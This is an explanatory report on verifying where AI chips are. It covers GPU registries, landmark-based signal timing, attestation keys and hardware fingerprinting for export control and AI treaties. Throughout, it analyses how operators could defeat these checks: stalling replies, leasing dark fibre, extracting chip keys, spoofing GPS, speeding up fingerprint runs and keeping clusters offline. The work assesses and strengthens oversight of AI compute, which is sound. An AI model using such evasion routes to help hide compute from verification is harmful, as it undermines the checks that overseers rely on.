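# Location verification and GPU registries as complements to compute verification for AI chips

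## Why does checking how chips are used require knowing where they are?

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Many people call any such chip a GPU because Nvidia's AI chips descend from graphics processors. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips running for months, and only a handful of companies can make them. Governments that want some control over AI have therefore focused on the chips, which take up space, use electricity and are shipped across borders. The United States restricts which countries may buy the most capable ones. Researchers have also proposed international agreements under which states would limit certain kinds of AI development and check one another's chips to verify compliance.

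Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, converts a chip by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, though real performance can differ from these specifications. One H100-equivalent needs about 1 kW, including the rest of the facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts a site of 10,000 at roughly 10 MW, which is probably a little low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents drawing over 10 GW before overheads, or about 0.7 kW each. A whole facility draws around twice its chips' rated power, and Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 2.5 for newer Nvidia servers, which gives 1.3 to 1.7 kW. The 1 kW figure is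 still close enough for judging how conspicuous a site would be.

Compute verification means checking claims about how AI chips are used, for example that no large training run took place. The checker might rerun part of the declared workload (the program the chips ran, such as training a model or serving one to users) and compare the results. Or the checker might use instruments outside the chip to measure a side channel, a physical trace of computation such as power draw or network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting devices to every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The devices store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passes, and the operator must later produce data matching whichever hashes the checker picks. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200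 random picks have about a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

Compute verification starts from a cable that someone has agreed to let the checker tap. A site is declared if its operator has reported its AI chips to the checker, and undeclared if nobody has reported it. Cankaya and colleagues put undeclared computing "fully outside of the scope" of their design.

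### What a perfect check can miss

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips under an agreement that forbids large training runs. Inspectors check all of them and correctly find that they comply, but the country is doing the forbidden training runs on another 20,000 chips in a building it never declared. Sampling more records would not have helped the inspectors, because they could only draw records from declared buildings.

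Whether 20,000 hidden chips are enough to matter depends on how much computing the agreement allows in a single training run. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap the number of operations per run, one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision long common in training. If the hidden chips reach a third of that speed, they pass the lowest cap in under two days and the middle one in two and a half weeks, but need nearly five years to pass the highest. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so the cap has to fall over time to stay useful, and a hidden stock of fixed size becomes more dangerous as it falls.

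Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards relied heavily on inspecting facilities, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists among the reasons the agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency afterwards began to use much broader information about each state.

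Declarations have to be both correct and complete, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) put it in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide the checker's job into four tasks: confirming that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no undeclared data centres or large scattered collections of chips that could do such work instead. A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks and will choose the easiest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 99% of cheating at declared sites and 10% at undeclared ones, the whole arrangement would catch about 10%. This approximation ignores the extra cost of building in secret and the possibility that a cheat spreads small violations across several tasks.

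Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that governments can be confident that no covert, dangerous AI development is under way if nearly all AI chips are accounted for and verifiably doing something else. They call finding the chips "often" a necessary step. A possible exception is a chip that runs only under a licence from an international regulator, which might be governable wherever it was. But this works only for chips with such controls built in, and Scher and Thiergart thought the chips of 2024 were probably too insecure to hold out against a capable state. Verifying how existing chips are used therefore requires knowing where they are.

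### Three problems, unevenly studied

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under a control regime, meaning monitoring strong enough to detect and stop violations. This requires preventing the misuse of monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that have stayed hidden.

| Problem | Solved when | Methods that serve it |
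|---|---|---|
| Misuse of monitored chips | No monitored facility breaks the agreement | Inspectors, cameras, rerunning declared work, power and network measurements on site |
| New chips | All new chips, in quantities above the agreed threshold, enter monitored facilities | Production tracking, a GPU registry, controls on transfers |
| Hidden chips | All existing chips above that threshold are found and brought in | Satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers, intelligence |

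A GPU registry records individual AI chips, their holders and their declared locations, and is updated at each transfer. It is mainly used to track new chips from the factory onwards. Baker and colleagues think a chip-by-chip record is helpful but not strictly necessary, since owners could declare whole clusters. Location verification means checking that a chip is where its holder says it is, for instance by timing signals sent to it. It is mostly used to test whether the registry's entries are true, though it could also reveal that a monitored chip had left its site. It cannot find a chip that was never registered and never responds to signals. Power measurement inside a declared data centre helps establish what known chips are doing, and a utility's records across a region might point to a building nobody declared.

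Finding hidden chips also depends on tracking new ones. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. Each new chip that goes elsewhere adds to the number that the search must find.

When Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight published proposals, they found that misuse of monitored chips received the most attention. They list 15 kinds of policy for that problem, 11 for new chips and 8 for hidden ones. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations and six include satellite surveillance, but two include nothing for finding hidden capacity. These counts are crude because they depend on how finely one splits the categories, and half of the proposals are surveys of verification methods, not complete agreements. The lower attention to hidden chips is still worrying, because Koopmanschap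 and Barten expect the search for them to fail before efforts on the other two problems as violations need less computing and hidden sites can be smaller.

Accounting for chips can restrain large-scale work, but it does little to stop a researcher with one server. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research. It reserves monitoring of chip use for declared chips and lists separate tools for covert projects, such as whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The paper also cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came out of experiments on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

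### Export control and treaties ask for different things

Export control is about whether a chip is in a country where it is allowed to be. An amendment before the US House of Representatives (2026) would require exported chips to carry a mechanism for verifying whether they have been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Diversion means moving a chip to a place or holder that its sale or licence did not allow. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the White House likewise wanted assurance that chips "are not in countries of concern". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the legislation, wants exported chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to", according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

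Verifying an international agreement is far more demanding than enforcing export controls, because it requires accounting for all relevant chips. For export control, knowing which country a chip is in is usually enough. Under a treaty, the country is itself the party under suspicion, so proof that a chip is in China or the United States is of little use without knowing whether it sits in a declared building. The two uses also cover different chips. American export rules apply to goods subject to American law, and the chipmaker's sales records give the checker a starting list. A treaty would also have to cover chips that never crossed a border, including those that China designs and makes for itself, and chips sold years before anyone thought of keeping such a list.

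The two also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. Avellar and Grunewald argue that an export check is worth having if it makes evasion more costly, even when a determined smuggler can beat it. By that standard, tracking 95% of chips would be a great success. But Koopmanschap and Barten give a world total of 20.2 million chips, so the untracked 5% would be about a million, or fifty times the hidden stock in the example above. The expected opponents differ too. Avellar and Grunewald consider brokers, shell companies and state-backed buyers, while Scher and Thiergart assume a government that may spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

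Avellar and Grunewald suggest export enforcement as a good place to test tools that an AI treaty might later need. That seems right for the tools, but success there would be much weaker evidence about whether anyone can draw up a complete account of the world's chips.

### Four questions about one chip

Where a chip is, which chip it is, who holds it and what it is doing are separate questions, but they sound so closely related that people can easily mistake a check that answers one for an answer to the rest.

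Avellar and Grunewald describe an alleged smuggling case in which the expected location held the wrong machines. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker, conspired to send servers with restricted chips to China. To satisfy an inspection, the scheme allegedly used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and copied serial numbers, in place of the shipped servers. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels at the site would not have noticed that the real servers were gone.

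Knowing who holds a chip does not reveal where it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the total. (It searched only for large facilities, so a wider search would find more.) A chip's location can also leave its ownership unclear. The chip can stay in the same rack while another company acquires its owner, or a shell company can conceal the buyer from the start. Measuring distance would not detect either case, which is why Avellar and Grunewald treat the legitimacy of the end user as a separate check from the location of the chip.

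The holder of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* distinguishes how much computing exists, who owns it and who uses it, and the group keeps a separate dataset for each. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so a customer in another country can use them over a network, an arrangement called remote access, without any hardware changing hands. As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, although service providers who knowingly supported certain weapons or military-intelligence uses could need a licence. A genuine chip could therefore be in a permitted country, with a lawful owner, and still be used to train a model for a company that could not legally have bought it.

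## How can signal delay show where a chip is?

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within a millisecond must be close to the sender. Most published methods based on this fact come from work on cloud storage, where customers wanted to know whether a provider had quietly moved their data abroad. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed doing the same for exported AI chips. The method needs a network connection, a secret key inside the chip, and trusted computers at known places, called landmark servers. Recent Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security modules that could probably support this method after a firmware update.

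### The exchange, step by step

An undated outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, turns the proposal into a working procedure. Put together with Brass and Aarne's account, a check of one chip goes roughly like this:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, and each side proves its identity to the other. The landmark passes the chip's address to other landmarks near the place where the chip is supposed to be.
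2. A landmark sends a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and notes the time.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature. The time between sending and receiving is the round-trip time. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result.
5. Each landmark converts its time into a greatest possible distance, which draws a circle on the map. The chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

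The number has to be unpredictable because an operator who knew it beforehand could have the chip sign it in advance, then send the signed reply from a computer near the landmark. The signature ties the reply to one chip, provided nobody has extracted the chip's key. Most GPUs cannot run the network protocol, so the server's CPU passes the messages between the chip and the landmark. The outline requires that the CPU be able to relay signed replies but not create them.

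Landmarks also have to prove their identity, at least where the chip itself acts on the result, for example by refusing to run outside a permitted region. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an engineer at the chip firm Rambus points out that the owner of a private data centre can set up fake Google servers and make a chip register that it is 5 ms from a real one. The chip's clock does not matter, since the landmark can do all the timing.

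### From time to distance

The signal has to cover the distance twice within the measured time, which gives

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed.

This holds even if the message and the reply take different routes, because neither route can be shorter than the straight line between the two places. Any other delay, such as a congested router or the time the chip takes to sign, lengthens the round trip and makes the circle bigger. Each of the 20 measurements therefore gives a true upper limit on the distance, and the shortest gives the tightest limit.

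Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a signal takes 1 ms to reach the chip and return at that speed, the chip is at most 100 km away. At the vacuum speed of 300,000 km a second, which no signal can exceed, the limit is 150 km. A strict verifier uses the 150 km limit because an operator could send the reply by radio or by laser between satellites, and these links carry signals at nearly the vacuum speed. Brass and Aarne doubt that this would be easy, since converting the signal from fibre to radio or laser and back also takes time.

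Suppose a company declares that a chip is in a data centre near Singapore, and the chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 1 ms. The chip is then within 100 km of the landmark if the signal travelled over fibre, or within 150 km if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 ms over fibre and more than 17 ms over a perfect radio link. The 1 ms reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but it doesn't establish the country, because a circle of 100 km around Singapore also covers the southern tip of Malaysia and some Indonesian islands. That is precise enough for an export official checking that the chip is not in China, but not for a treaty inspector who needs to know which building it is in.

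The strict figure, full light speed, makes it harder for honest owners to prove where their chips are. In an example from Brass and Aarne, a chip in Tokyo has its nearest landmark in Osaka, and the one-way delay, taken from real network data, is 4.665 ms. At fibre speed the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which is just short of China. At full light speed the limit grows to 1,400 km and the circle includes part of north-eastern China, so the delay no longer proves that the chip is outside the country. After some trials with real delays, Brass and Aarne thought correctly declared chips might fail the strict test more than half the time. In this example, a landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem.

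### A slow reply proves little

An operator can always delay a reply by holding it back or sending it over a longer route, but cannot remove the time the signal needs to cover the distance. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one could come from a distant chip, a nearby chip whose operator is stalling, or a nearby chip on a bad connection.

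Slow connections are common. In the data that Brass and Aarne used, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away. A signal in fibre can travel 20,000 km, half the Earth's circumference, and back in 200 ms, so a slower reply could have come from anywhere on the planet.

The burden of proof therefore has to lie with the chip's holder. Brass and Aarne suggest a hard time limit for the reply, after which the checker cannot rule out that the chip is in a restricted place and should look further. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that a deliberately slowed reply would produce a suspiciously wide area of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. But an honest data centre with poor connections would look just as suspicious. The implementation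 outline is more careful and would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern over hours or days. A steady history also makes a chip easier to judge, since a sudden jump in delay may mean someone has moved it, though it may also mean a network company has changed its routes.

The harm from added delay depends on how the checker calculates location. Some systems estimate distance from delay and choose the most likely location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version that bases this estimate on each landmark's past measurements. This gives a more precise answer, but an operator can shift the estimate by delaying replies to only some landmarks. In a 2010 experiment that Brass and Aarne cite, attackers shifted a target's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping notice. A safer method uses each delay only to draw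 a circle showing how far the chip could be from that landmark. Extra delay cannot push the chip's true position outside the area where the circles overlap, but it can enlarge that area until it also covers a false address.

Estimating distance more tightly also lets an operator gain by speeding up replies. Ordinary internet traffic is much slower than light in a straight fibre because it takes detours. In Brass and Aarne's example, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. Under the outline, landmarks would time one another, and a curve fitted to cover about 95% of the results would give smaller circles than the physical limit does. An operator could make replies faster than the curve allows for, and so make a chip seem closer than it is, by leasing dark fibre, which is spare optical cable that carries nobody else's traffic. Brass and Aarne roughly estimate that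 one strand between Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave, and Gdansk in Poland would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

The outline lists dark fibre among attacks that require a lot of money and expertise and that other checks, such as tracing a message's route, might expose. That seems fair for a broker moving a few hundred servers. But a government with its own telecoms companies probably already has the cable, so a treaty verifier would have to use the physical limit and accept larger circles.

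### Landmarks, borders and satellites

Only a quick reply shows that a chip is close to a landmark, so every chip needs a landmark nearby. The longest acceptable delay depends on the distance from the landmark to the nearest place where the chip is not allowed.

| Landmark in | Restricted place | Distance | Reply must arrive within, at fibre speed | Reply must arrive within, at full light speed |
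|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

Almost any decent connection within Singapore would meet the first limit. A chip that really is in Gdansk has less than a millisecond on the strict reading, including signing time.

Brass and Aarne accordingly want a few landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia, they would give each major city or subregion its own. They estimate a total of several dozen at most. The outline recommends especially dense coverage around Taiwan and South Korea. It also warns that internet providers in countries with thin infrastructure may send domestic traffic abroad and back, which makes a local chip look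 distant. It recommends data centres with direct connections to the chip users' own providers.

A landmark inside a restricted country would make the results more precise, but that country's agents could compromise it. Brass and Aarne cite work from 2021 in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the calculated position by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol designed to withstand such attacks. The parties sign their timing messages, and the calculation is meant to find a position that fits the geometry even if a large fraction of the participants are lying.

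Export control regulators can mostly avoid the problem by keeping their landmarks in permitted countries such as Malaysia or Poland. An agreement between the United States and China would need landmarks inside both countries, connected through networks that the inspected state regulates.

GPS is accurate to about 3 m in good conditions, but the checker has to trust both the signals and the device, because a GPS receiver works out its own position from the signals that reach it and then reports the answer. Researchers have faked the signals with a set-up that cost about $200, and another group used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. The signals also often cannot get through the walls of a data centre.

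Some newer satellite services, including one on Europe's Galileo system, authenticate their signals, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says these may be harder to fake. The outline would use them as a supplement at sites near restricted borders, where timing is weakest and owners might agree to install an antenna. Brass and Aarne caution that someone might be able to record even encrypted military signals and replay them.

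### What happened when people tried it

Alpay and Alpay tested the timing method as ordinary cloud customers, without a signing key or help from Nvidia, so they identified each chip by its timing quirks instead of a signature. For one rented GPU, supposedly in Sofia, they tried 48 public reference points with known positions and got usable times from 30. They drew a circle around each of these to show how far away the GPU could be, based on signal speed in fibre. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, so the overlap was the size of a continent.

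They then checked a list of false addresses against the overlap and report that it excluded 9 of 11, but their published list has ten false addresses and the true one. The only false address it did not exclude was Reykjavik, some 3,700 km from Sofia. They needed other evidence to rule it out, such as the Bulgarian network operator behind the connection.

Better landmarks made a large difference. The test of a second machine, which contained one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices at registered positions. Of the 169 probes that got a response, one reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered position, probably because that position was wrong, so the calculation excluded it. The other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false sites. The nearest probe got its reply in 0.79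 ms, which means the chip was within 79 km of that probe. The method placed a much older V100 chip, in an area with fewer probes, within 270 km of its declared site. There the tightest limit from any single probe was 298 km, and the measurements again ruled out all 11 false sites.

These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were easy. As far as is known, nobody was trying to deceive the testers. The false addresses on the published list are cities such as Sydney, Tokyo and New York, and it is easy to rule out Sydney for a machine in Sofia. An export official would care more about ruling out a neighbouring country, and the tests provide little evidence on that. Alpay and Alpay also calculated every distance using the speed of light in fibre. Using the full speed of light instead would increase the B200's 79 km to about 118 km and the V100's 298 km to about 447 km, and neither circle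 would be small enough to tell Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

Other accuracy figures fall in the same range. The implementation outline cites a 2022 study that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and 2024 work that achieved similar accuracy in the United States using 450. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for a US bill that would require location checks, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km). Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* gives a wider range of tens to hundreds of miles. Given the V100 result, Burga's range is the safer one to plan with. Scher and Thiergart, who had treaties in mind, rated the method highly feasible but "relatively low precision".

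### Cost and readiness

In 2024 Brass and Aarne estimated that a location verification system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They tentatively put the cost of each server at $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of both ranges, 36 servers would cost about $810,000 over three years, which is consistent with their estimate.

Newer estimates are much higher. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. The annual range matches an estimate from the same institute, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Both the number of servers and the price of each have risen, and the price is now about four times the top of the old range. The network's cost is still small compared with that of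 the hardware. Burga's figures imply about $25,000 for an H100, so the most expensive version of the network costs as much each year as 500 of those chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found in September 2026 that signal timing was the cheapest of the options in the US bill, which also allows site inspections and sworn statements.

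Building the network from scratch may be unnecessary. An early demonstration on H100 chips used servers rented from Google's cloud, according to Transformer, and the outline also recommends renting. In 2025 Scher and Thiergart expected the method to take two to four years, but Avellar and Grunewald now list it among measures that governments could have working in about one year. Nvidia already has software that estimates a chip's location from the signal delay between the chip and Nvidia's own servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

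### Chips that do not answer

A chip can reply to the landmarks only when it is switched on and connected. They cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, so diversion on the way to the customer would go undetected until the chip failed to report from its destination. An owner can also prevent a reply by unplugging the chip, blocking the landmarks at the firewall or declining to run the software.

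Burga argues that a missing response is still useful. A chip that someone takes offline doesn't reveal that it was smuggled, but it does stop confirming its location, so officials can concentrate on the chips that have stopped responding. For this to work, legitimate chips must rarely stop responding, or their owners must explain why in advance, and the outline would require owners to report resales and retirements. Hardware failure alone should not cause many false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. Breakdowns would therefore be a poor explanation if several hundred chips from one shipment stopped responding in the same month.

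Some data centres, however, deliberately have no outside connection, usually for security. CAIS Action Fund responds that the US bill lets such sites comply through on-site audits or certification by an American company that controls the chips. That may be enough for export licences. The exemption would be more dangerous under a treaty, because a training run needs fast links between its chips but no internet connection. A state could disconnect a whole cluster, cite military secrecy, and train a model there without any landmark getting a reply from its chips.

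## How does the checker know which chip answered?

Suppose the operator of a data centre in Singapore ships its chips to Shenzhen and leaves a cheap computer running at the old address. If the landmark accepted any reply, that computer could answer within a millisecond and the chips would appear to still be in Singapore. If only the registered chip can produce a valid reply, the computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and send the answer back. That detour adds at least 26 ms over fibre, which the timing test would detect.

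The Rambus engineer quoted by Semiconductor Engineering calls this problem "solvable with authenticated network connectivity". Brass and Aarne write that nearly every timing scheme has two components, distance and proof of identity, but they concentrated on distance and left most questions about identity to later research. The usual solution is a secret key stored in the chip. A newer proposal is to identify the chip by its manufacturing irregularities.

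### A key set at the factory

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and firmware, made with a secret key stored on the chip. Nvidia offers it as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a cloud customer's data from the owner of the machine. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together for the H100 from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages:

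1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique key into fuses on the chip. Only a dedicated security processor on the chip can read it.
2. When the chip starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. Altered firmware would therefore lead to a different key.
3. The checker collects a chain of five certificates. The chip signs the certificate for the attestation key with its factory key, and the rest of the chain leads up to Nvidia's root certificate. The checker uses its own copy of the root, because a tampered driver could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
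4. The chip sends a report containing 64 records of its firmware and settings, signed with the attestation key. The checker compares them with Nvidia's reference values.

In a location check, a valid signature on the landmark's random number shows that whatever holds the chip's key answered within the measured time.

Much of this is already in use. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same procedure for its Hopper chips, such as the H100, and the newer Blackwell generation. Intel runs a service that checks both the H100 and Blackwell's B200 (Intel, 2026), so the checker need not rely on Nvidia to run the check, although the certificates still lead back to Nvidia. The main change would be to repeat the check for as long as the chip was in service, since an Nvidia developer page describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up.

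A chip can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia repairs some Hopper chips by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, and according to an Nvidia advisory, this changes the measurements that the checker compares. A location checker should therefore treat an unexpected measurement differently from an invalid signature, because only the signature is evidence of which chip answered.

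### When the key is not enough

Someone in possession of a chip may be able to extract its keys, because Nvidia did not design the scheme to resist advanced physical attacks. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists such attacks as out of scope. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper from a vendor and an advocacy group, calls the private key "unextractable", but Nvidia's own description of the threats it planned for does not support that claim.

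If someone extracted the chip's key, the cheap computer in Singapore could use it to sign for the chip in Shenzhen. The signatures would be valid and the replies fast, so the landmark's checks would not detect the substitution.

Each chip has its own key, so an operator would have to repeat the extraction for every chip it wanted to hide. Gu and colleagues think such attacks carry a high risk of destroying the chip. That risk would probably deter a broker who wants to resell a few hundred working servers. A government could accept losing some chips while it learned how to extract keys, and a treaty would have to plan for that.

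### Identifying a chip by its irregularities

Even chips of the same model differ slightly when they leave the factory, and a hardware fingerprint is a measurement of these differences. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) told GPUs apart by timing drawing operations, which ran slightly faster or slower depending on the speed of each processing unit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed hard-to-fake identifiers for AI chips as an unsolved problem, and suggested engraving them during manufacture or adding special circuits.

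*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip with software alone. Before a chip is sold, someone runs a fingerprinting program on it many times, each time with a different random number called a seed, and stores the results. After the sale, a landmark sends the chip one of these seeds. The chip runs the program and returns the result, which the checker compares with the stored one. As with a signature, the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

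The program makes threads on the GPU race to update a shared counter. A GPU contains many streaming multiprocessors, which are groups of cores that work in parallel; an H200 has 132. In each round, one thread in every multiprocessor waits briefly and then adds one to the counter. The value each thread reads depends on how many others updated the counter before it, and the order of updates differs slightly between chips. The seed determines which threads take part and how long they wait. The values from many rounds make up the fingerprint.

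Each seed must be unpredictable and used only once, like the random number in a signed challenge. Otherwise the operator could leave a recorded answer in Singapore and ship the chip elsewhere. This makes registration slow, because the checker must measure the chip on every seed before sale. One check a day for five years requires about 1,825 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in Tee and Happel's test, and 2.9 seconds per run, that is almost twelve hours of measurement per chip. Weekly checks would need under two hours.

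### The test on 24 chips

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For every chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registration record and the other two as later checks. They found the stored fingerprint closest to each check run and noted whether it came from the same chip, then combined the results over the possible ways of splitting the ten runs.

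| Method | Correct chip | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One check run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Two check runs, using the better match | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

The second run helps because a chip occasionally produces a fingerprint unlike its usual ones, and two odd results in a row are rare. In another test, on 8 chips and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

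This is a good result for a first attempt, but the intervals mainly reflect variation between runs, and 24 chips are too few to show much about how often two chips in a much larger group would look alike. The test was also easier than a location checker's task. Tee and Happel picked the best match among 24 candidates, whereas a checker who expects a particular chip has to decide whether the reply is close enough to that chip's record. This requires a cut-off, and Tee and Happel do not report how often a cut-off would reject the right chip or accept a wrong one. An operator with thousands of chips could also search them for the one most like the chip it wanted to move.

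### Why 2.9 seconds is too long

If a computation is short, the checker can count its duration as travel time, which only slightly enlarges the area where the chip could be. A fingerprint run takes about 2.9 seconds. Counted as travel time over fibre, that would allow a distance of 290,000 km, so the timing would not rule out any location on Earth.

So the checker has to subtract the run's expected time from the measured response time. An operator who can finish the run sooner can hide extra distance, up to half the time saved multiplied by the signal speed. Finishing the run 1% faster than expected saves 29 ms, enough at fibre speed to hide 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen.

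| Run finishes early by | Time saved | Distance hidden at fibre speed | Distance hidden at full light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.29 ms | 29 km | 44 km |
| 0.1% | 2.9 ms | 290 km | 435 km |
| 1% | 29 ms | 2,900 km | 4,350 km |
| 7% | 203 ms | 20,300 km | 30,450 km |

With a 7% speed-up the chip could be anywhere on Earth. Tee and Happel mention two ways to gain time, making the program more efficient and running the chip at a higher clock speed, and either might yield more than 1%. Repeating the measurement and keeping the shortest time works well against network delays but not against a speed-up, which is present in every run. Irregular timing on honest chips is also a problem, because if normal runs vary by 1%, the checker must either reject honest chips or allow every chip an extra 29 ms.

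Signing also takes time, but the operator can't hand the job to a faster machine while the key stays inside the chip. Faster hardware is a long-known danger in distance bounding, the general technique of proving closeness by a quick reply. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) notes that a dishonest device can use specialised hardware to answer sooner than the checker expects.

### What a usable fingerprint would need

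The simplest remedy is a shorter run. To keep the gain from a 1% speed-up below 100 km at fibre speed, the whole run must take at most 100 ms, about a thirtieth of its current time. For a 10% speed-up, the limit is 10 ms. But Tee and Happel repeat the race over many rounds to make the chip's pattern stand out from the noise, so a shorter run would probably be less accurate.

Another option is to time something other than the fingerprint. According to *Quantifying pervasive authentication* (2009), most distance-bounding protocols time a rapid exchange on one channel and handle the cryptography on an ordinary one. This is hard to do with a fingerprint because, unless the rapid answer itself depends on the chip, the computer left in Singapore can give it while the chip in Shenzhen takes 2.9 seconds to produce the fingerprint.

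It might also be possible to choose a calculation that nobody can speed up. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) relies on physically unclonable functions, special circuits whose response time an attacker cannot skip or shorten by working in parallel. The designs still need work, and the circuits would have to be built into new chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary GPUs and calculations in which each step needs the previous step's result, so extra cores do not help. A higher clock speed still would. The tests are also meant to measure how much work a GPU is doing, so they would not identify an individual chip.

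An earlier scheme, *SAGE* (2022), has a GPU compute a checksum of its own code and treats a correct answer within a time limit as evidence that nobody has altered the code. Gu and colleagues describe its checker as a program on the same computer, so there is no long-distance travel time to confuse with computing time.

Besides speed, the scheme needs a fingerprint that stays the same when one chip repeats a seed, differs between chips and changes with every seed. The most demanding requirement is that nobody without the chip can calculate the answer in time, even with the program and other chips' answers. Tee and Happel think this will be hard to establish and expect it to take several rounds of attempts to break the scheme.

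### A map of memory delays

Alpay and Alpay, whose location tests relied on timing quirks instead of keys, use a different fingerprint, a table of how long each multiprocessor on the GPU takes to read data from several places in the chip's shared memory. Their program lets only one multiprocessor read at a time, so they do not slow one another down. Distances and routes inside the chip make some reads slower than others.

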